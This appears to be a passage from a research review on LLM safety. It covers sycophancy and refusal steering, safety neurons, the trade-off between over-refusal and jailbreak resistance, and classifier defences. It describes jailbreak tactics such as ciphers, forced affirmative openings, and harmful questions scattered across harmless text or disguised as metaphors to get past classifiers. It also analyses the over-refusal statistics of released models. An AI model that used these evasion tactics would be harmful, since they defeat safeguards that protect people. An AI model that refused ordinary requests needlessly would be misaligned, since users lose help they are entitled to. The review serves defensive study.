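Steering along a vector that has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with both the sycophantic and genuine agreement directions affects both behaviors, even though the model represents them separately. Buchan found something similar. The activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied distinct regions, but his steering direction overlapped with both about equally. This overlap doesn't explain why steering had a much larger effect on sycophantic agreement. He studied only one 8B model in detail, and the method had too little effect on a Mistral model for a proper comparison.

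If a direction meant to reduce sycophancy actually makes a model say no more often, it would probably make the model refuse more harmful requests too. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that reducing sycophancy protects against jailbreaks. Buchan suggests that his direction may overlap with the refusal direction but did not measure the overlap. In Li and colleagues' experiments, overlap with the refusal direction predicted changes in attack success. Researchers who use steering to test the common-cause hypothesis therefore need to include true claims as well as harmless requests, to check that the model hasn't just become more negative.

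### Shared neurons that must behave differently

Separate directions can still involve the same neurons, because a direction is a pattern across many neurons. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three 7B models before and after preference training for safety, and ranked neurons by how much their activations had changed. They copied the activations of the top 20,000 neurons from the safety-trained model into the model without that training, which restored over 90% of the improvement in safety. Copying activations from randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had no such effect.

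When the researchers repeated the search after training for helpfulness, they found many of the same neurons. Neurons found after training for reasoning or information extraction matched the safety neurons much less well, so the overlap is not just a result of any preference training changing the same neurons.

About 15,000 neurons were common to safety and helpfulness. Chen and colleagues swapped these neurons' activations between the safety-trained and helpful versions of each model. Giving the safety-trained Llama 2 the helpful version's activations raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 and its cost score, where higher means less safe, by 9.7. The reverse swap lowered the cost score by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5. Scores for Mistral and Gemma changed in the same directions.

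Safety and helpfulness depend on the same neurons but require different activation patterns, so a developer can't simply turn these neurons down. Multiplying all their activations by one number, as in the H-Neuron experiments, can't produce a new pattern. The experiment that found this overlap measured ordinary helpfulness, as rated by a scoring model. It shows that making a model more helpful can make it less safe, but not that safety and false acceptance share these neurons.

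One study connects refusing harmful requests with rejecting false premises. In *Squish and Release*, Oh and Attie (2026) tested OLMo-2 7B on 500 series of professional tasks. Each series rested on a false premise, and each task built on the previous output as if it were correct. By the final task, the model almost always wrote documents that relied on the premise. Oh and Attie argue that the model still detects the falsehood, but that the pressure of the conversation suppresses a safety circuit that would otherwise make it object.

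The paper tried to reactivate the supposed circuit by recording the model's activations while it refused an order to commit war crimes, then inserting them into the last eight of its 32 layers during the final task. The paper counts 383 of the 500 series (76.6%) as improved, but the model went from complying to properly rejecting the premise in only 63 of these. In the other 320, it expressed doubt and then wrote the document anyway, which the paper's own grading treats as a failure.

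The evidence that detection had been suppressed is also weak. The model rejected the premise of the first task, before the pressure had built up, in only 52 of the 500 series. In the other 448, its behaviour doesn't show that it ever noticed the problem. Inserting activations from a forceful refusal might make the model more reluctant about any task, including one with a sound premise. The paper also gives two different compliance rates for the final task, 99.8% and 89.6%.

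In a control experiment by Oh and Attie, activations recorded from prompts with false premises improved 45.4% of the series, while those from matching prompts with true premises improved none. This shows that the source of the activations matters, but not that the model would accept true premises after the intervention. Testing that would require inserting the refusal activations into series where nothing is wrong.

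If the effect is real, it suggests that refusing harmful requests and objecting to false claims overlap at the stage where the model declines. Activations from refusing to help with a war crime would help the model object to a false medical claim because both replies involve holding back. This fits the finding that refusals due to harm and refusals due to ignorance share a dominant direction. But the model could still need to recognize harm and false premises separately, and strengthening a shared way of declining could easily make it decline too much.

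## Comparing released models on over-refusal and jailbreak resistance

A model that declines more requests will stop more jailbreaks, but it will also refuse harmless questions more often. Released models have often shown this tradeoff. However, developers have made some models and products safer with few extra refusals, so the size of the tradeoff is not fixed.

### Two ways to stop the same jailbreaks

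Suppose that an invented model gives every request a score for how harmful it seems, and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold. Scores for each kind of request follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for harmless requests, 3 for plainly harmful ones, and 1.5 for harmful ones disguised by a jailbreak. The model then refuses this share of each kind:

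share refused = 1 − Φ(threshold − average score)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

| Version of the model | Harmless requests refused | Disguised harmful requests refused | Plain harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| threshold of 2 | 2.3% | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| threshold of 1 | 15.9% | 69.1% | 97.7% |
| threshold of 2, disguised requests average 2.5 | 2.3% | 69.1% | 84.1% |

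Lowering the threshold to 1 is a threshold shift, while raising the average score of disguised requests to 2.5 improves discrimination. Both changes stop the same share of jailbreaks, but lowering the threshold makes the model refuse about seven times as many harmless requests as raising the score does.

Lowering the threshold causes more wrongful refusals than the percentages suggest, because most requests are harmless. If 10 requests in 10,000 are disguised harmful ones, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 stops about four more of them but refuses about 1,360 more harmless requests. The tradeoff also worsens as the threshold falls. Lowering it from 1 to 0 would raise refusals of disguised harmful requests from 69.1% to 93.3%, but the model would then refuse half of all harmless requests.

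Some jailbreaks weaken refusal without hiding the harm. In the invented model, such an attack might leave the average score at 3 but raise the threshold to 3.5 for that prompt, so the model would again refuse only 30.9%. Preventing that rise would bring refusal back to 84.1% without adding refusals of ordinary harmless requests, because those contain no jailbreak.

Reducing overcompliance has almost no downside if a model's tendency to comply is what lets an attack raise its refusal threshold. But if that tendency sets the model's everyday threshold, reducing it means more over-refusal. Gao and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so their results fit either possibility.

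### The trade-off among models of 2023 and 2024

The best-known evidence for a trade-off is *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), which tested 32 models from eight families. A language model wrote toxic requests and rewrote each one into five safe requests that still sounded dangerous. The benchmark kept the 80,000 rewrites that a majority of three other models judged safe. The main comparison used about 1,000 of these that several leading models had refused, along with 600 toxic requests.

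Models that refused more of the toxic requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. The Spearman correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 means the models fall in the same order on both.

The pattern also appears across versions of a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. An early version refused 57.4% of the hard harmless requests. A version from 2024 refused only 12.7% of them, but it refused only 62% of the toxic requests. Cui and colleagues think that the change that reduced refusals of harmless requests also made the model less safe.

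The same experiment contains an exception to the trade-off. GPT-4-turbo and the 2024 version of GPT-3.5-turbo both refused 12.7% of the hard harmless requests, yet the GPT-4 models were much safer. Two models that refuse harmless requests equally often can therefore differ greatly in how well they recognise harmful ones.

Cui and colleagues also gave four models a system prompt that asked them to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5-turbo then refused about 35 percentage points more toxic requests and about 55 points more harmless ones. The invented model offers a way to check whether this was a threshold shift. Under its assumptions, the distance between the average scores of toxic and harmless requests is:

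distance = Φ⁻¹(share of toxic requests refused) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless requests refused)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of Φ, converts a share back into a score. If the 2024 version's rates are the starting point, the distance was 1.45 before the system prompt and about 1.42 after it. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded, but a pure threshold shift would leave the distance unchanged, and here it is nearly so. The result also agrees with Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that system prompts mostly change how readily models refuse.

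The correlation of 0.89 is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than it appears, because the toxic requests were undisguised, so the safety ranking measures only direct refusal. A model can refuse almost every plain request and still comply with one disguised by a jailbreak template or a cipher. Cui and colleagues also applied several jailbreak defences to GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-70b. Most of the defences increased refusals of both toxic and harmless requests, but these tests used the same undisguised requests.

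How Cui and colleagues chose the hard requests may also have inflated the correlation. They estimate that their filter could let through a small share of toxic requests, at most about 1.8%. Even 1% of 80,000 would be 800 requests. Cautious models are especially likely to refuse these, so the hard set of 1,000 could contain many of them unless later checks removed them. A model would then appear to over-refuse partly because it had correctly refused harmful requests.

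### What newer comparisons measure

*TeleAI-Safety* (2025) ranked Claude-3.5 first among proprietary models for resisting jailbreaks, followed by GPT-5 and OpenAI's o1. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) found that jailbreaks widened the gap between models. Attack success stayed at or below 0.33% for Claude models and 1.75% for Kimi-k2.5, but reached 38.96% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

These rates can't show whether Claude models recognise more attacks or simply refuse more of everything. In *OR-Bench*, Claude-3.5-Sonnet refused 43.8% of the hard harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 6.7%, but pairing these figures with attack success rates from other benchmarks is unreliable. Benchmarks differ in their harmful requests, attacks, judges and scoring rules, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that these differences make attack success rates hard to compare. Two benchmarks may also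 have tested different versions of a model.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* separates a model's ordinary safety from the safety it loses under attack. This helps in studying jailbreaks because a model that fails on plain requests has a different problem from one that fails only when the requests are disguised. But it does not replace a test of over-refusal, because a lower threshold can make a model seem to withstand attacks better without making it better at recognising them. In the invented model, disguising harmful requests lowers refusal by 53 points when the threshold is 2, but by only 29 points when it is 1.

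Studies of particular defences more often report both rates. *TERM* (2026) proposes a method for adjusting a model's activations as it runs, and compares this method with seven other defences on three models. The method had the highest average defence success rate and the lowest over-refusal rate on all three. Shifting the refusal threshold can't improve both rates, so this result suggests that the method makes models better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. However, the method's developers ran the comparison themselves, and new attacks might give a less favourable result.

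Adjusting the strength of one defence usually trades safety against helpfulness. Lowet and Kurzeja strengthened their constitution adapters by subtracting the effect of the neutral texts. As they increased the strength of these modified adapters, the model resisted more attacks but answered fewer harmless requests. At the default strength, refusals of harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 points, about the same as when they steered the model along a refusal direction.

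For a similar loss of helpfulness, the stronger adapters improved defence against attacks that unfold over several messages by about 30 points, more than three times as much as steering toward refusal did. The trade-off between safety and helpfulness therefore depends on the method as well as on its strength. A developer who applies a crude method more strongly may conclude that safety requires a large loss of helpfulness, when a better method would have made the model safer for the same loss.

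Discrimination may be hardest to improve on the harmless requests that models already refuse. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) used simple classifiers to sort requests by a model's internal representations. The classifiers were accurate on normal and malicious requests but did poorly on harmless requests that the model tended to refuse. If the model represents these requests ambiguously, changing the refusal threshold will only exchange one kind of mistake for another.

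Zhao and colleagues' result is more encouraging because their harm score classified most wrongly refused requests as harmless. A model that already distinguishes these requests from harmful ones internally could stop refusing them without becoming easier to jailbreak. The two studies used different prompts and methods, so it is unclear how often this is possible.

### Why correlations cannot identify a common cause

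Scoring the same models on false acceptance, sycophancy, jailbreaks and over-refusal would help test the common-cause hypothesis. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) came closer to this than most studies. It evaluated 17 models on hallucination, social bias and harmful content, and found recurring failures, including sycophancy. But even if the models that hallucinated most were also the easiest to jailbreak, this would not show that one mechanism caused both.

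Suppose two developers each release four models. Developer A spends heavily on both factual accuracy and safety, with separate teams and training data for each. Developer B spends little on either.

| Model | False acceptance | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10% | 5% |
| A2 | 10% | 15% |
| A3 | 20% | 5% |
| A4 | 20% | 15% |
| B1 | 50% | 45% |
| B2 | 50% | 55% |
| B3 | 60% | 45% |
| B4 | 60% | 55% |

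Across all eight models, the correlation between false acceptance and attack success is 0.94, but within each developer's four models it is exactly zero. Knowing that A3 accepts more invented things than A1 gives no information about which is easier to jailbreak. The high overall correlation reflects only how much each developer invested.

*Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) found that models from the same organisation had more similar results across safety tasks than models from different organisations. Results also tended to be similar among models with related architectures and among bilingual models trained on the same languages. The 32 models in *OR-Bench* come from eight families, so they provide much less independent evidence than 32 unrelated models would.

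Shared training choices can hide a common mechanism as well as make one appear to exist. Suppose an eager model is more prone to both false acceptance and jailbreaks, and its developer responds by adding safety training. This might block the jailbreaks but leave false acceptance high. Across released models, the two failures could then appear unrelated even though the same eagerness contributed to both.

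Comparing models from a single developer would remove some of these differences, but successive models usually change in many ways at once. Two versions of the same model, trained differently in only one respect, make a better comparison. They can show whether that change in training affects both failures, but not whether the effects pass through the same neurons or directions.

### Rewarding useful replies that stay safe

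OpenAI trained one of these pairs to compare two kinds of safety training. In the older kind, the model learns to judge the request and then either answer fully or refuse. The newer kind, safe-completion training, is based on judging the reply instead. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* illustrates a problem with the older kind using two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same details about igniting pyrotechnics. The model answered fully when the request sounded like an engineering problem and refused when the wording was more suspicious.

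During reinforcement learning, safe-completion training gives each reply a score from 0 to 1 for safety, s, and another for helpfulness, h. The reward is their product:

r = h · s

In an invented example, a detailed dangerous answer might have a helpfulness score of h = 1 and a safety score of s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that withheld the dangerous details but explained the general safety rules might have h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model earns the highest reward by helping as much as it safely can, which can include explaining a refusal or suggesting an alternative.

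The two versions had the same architecture, pre-training data and amount of safety training. OpenAI tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and left its safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe replies, helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use requests and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests.

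Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, rated 90% of the new version's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version's in 30%. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, also improved on o3 in both safety and helpfulness, but GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways.

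The model could have made its large gain in helpfulness on malicious requests without answering any more of them. The helpfulness scale gives the lowest score to a bare refusal and a higher one to a reply that offers safety information or a harmless alternative. The averages also leave out unsafe replies, so they may cover somewhat different requests for each version.

These results are a counterexample to a fixed trade-off, but they are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because the prompts came from ordinary use of ChatGPT rather than a collection of attacks. A dual-use request can resemble a jailbreak that hides a harmful purpose behind a respectable one, but it has little in common with jailbreaks that use a cipher or tell the model to begin its reply with "Absolutely!".

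If the compliance hypothesis were right and a general eagerness to help were the main cause of harmful answers, rewarding helpfulness more strongly in this experiment should have made the model less safe. It did not, at least when the reward also penalised unsafe content. That penalty could have outweighed any increase in eagerness, so the hypothesis may still be right. Even so, developers can evidently make a model safer without making it less eager to help.

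### Putting a classifier around the model

A developer can also have a separate system check a model's conversations without changing the model itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's version of this approach. They wrote rules for permitted and restricted content, had language models generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop the model partway through.

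Their prototype, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, resisted jailbreaks well but refused far too often. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to break it, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to all ten target questions. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

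An improved version of the prototype refused about 1.74% of traffic and had a lower attack success rate on a sample of the participants' prompts. Sharma and colleagues had greatly expanded the rules for harmless content, added more variations to the training examples, and recalibrated the thresholds. Recalibration alone could not have reduced both kinds of error. The comparison somewhat favours the improved version, because the participants had designed their attacks against the prototype.

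Sharma and colleagues tested a version of their classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, using automated attacks that included kinds absent from the training data. The classifiers cut attack success from 86% to less than 5%. Refusals rose by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. The researchers had chosen thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping refusals of harmless requests below fixed limits, so the low refusal rate was partly a design requirement. The notable finding is how many attacks the classifiers could stop within those limits.

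An average over all traffic can hide a much larger increase in refusals for a few users. If one conversation in 100 concerned chemistry, and the whole increase fell on those conversations, an overall rise of 0.38 points would mean a rise of 38 points among them. That is an extreme case, but Sharma and colleagues report that the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

Attackers then exploited weaknesses in this design by scattering a harmful question across several pieces of harmless-looking text, or by having the model answer in metaphors that seemed innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) responded to these attacks with a classifier that reads each reply together with its prompt. To save computing, a lightweight first stage screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage.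 Because the first stage does not refuse anything itself, it can flag many harmless conversations without turning those users away.

When Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic for refusal. They contrast this with the 0.38% published for the earlier system. However, their own comparison of the systems puts the older design's rate at 0.073%, so the new design probably lowered the rate by much less than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%.

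The gain in security is also uncertain. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 attempts and one in the final system in about 198,000. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The results still show that strong protection can coexist with very few refusals overall, though not that the system is unbreakable. Experts outside the main testing programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version.

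A product can therefore avoid most of the trade-off between over-refusal and jailbreak resistance by using external classifiers, but their success doesn't explain why the underlying model fails. The model may comply as readily as before, and the same jailbreaks would work again if someone removed the classifiers.

The first stage of the 2026 system is partly an exception, because it is a probe that reads the guarded model's own activations. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, such a probe detected harmful exchanges almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's activations must therefore contain considerable information about harm, even during attacks, which would fit jailbreaks that weaken refusal without hiding the harm. But the result does not establish that this information was present early enough for the model to refuse, because the probe also reads activations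 while the model is writing its reply and may detect harm only after harmful content has begun to appear.

### Which parts of helpfulness have to fall

People use "helpfulness" to mean at least three things: how readily a model answers, how useful its answers are, and how much it defers to the user. A safer model needs less of some of these in some situations, but not less of all three.

A model has to become less willing to answer harmful requests, including disguised ones, and should also become less willing to answer questions that have no answer, such as one about an invented medicine. Neither change requires it to answer fewer ordinary questions. The 2024 comparisons show that developers often accepted more refusals of ordinary questions, but the classifier results show that they can avoid most of these refusals.

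A model's replies can become more useful even as it becomes less willing to comply. A model that declines to give dangerous instructions can still explain why, describe the risks, or point to a legitimate source. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a steering method meant to make refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. A benchmark that counts only refusals would not distinguish a constructive refusal from a bare "I can't help with that".

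Deference is harder to judge, because a good adviser sometimes changes their mind. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas with no agreed answer, recorded each model's position on a seven-point scale, and then presented an argument for a different position. When that position was no more than two points from the model's own, the models moved 30% to 50% of the distance toward it on average. When it was at least four points away, they moved 7% to 24%.

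The models responded differently to factual questions than to moral dilemmas. In a smaller test with four models and 17 factual questions, distance had no significant effect in three of the models, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move toward the suggested answer at all. A model can therefore be open to persuasion about a moral dilemma and still hold firm on a fact. Training that reduced every kind of yielding would lose that openness without necessarily making the model firmer on facts.

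Deference matters for jailbreaks when a model gives harmful help because the user flatters, pleads or insists. Reducing sycophancy seemed to help in these cases in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A model could resist this pressure more firmly and still follow a user's preferred format, accept a valid correction, or reconsider a moral judgment after a good argument.
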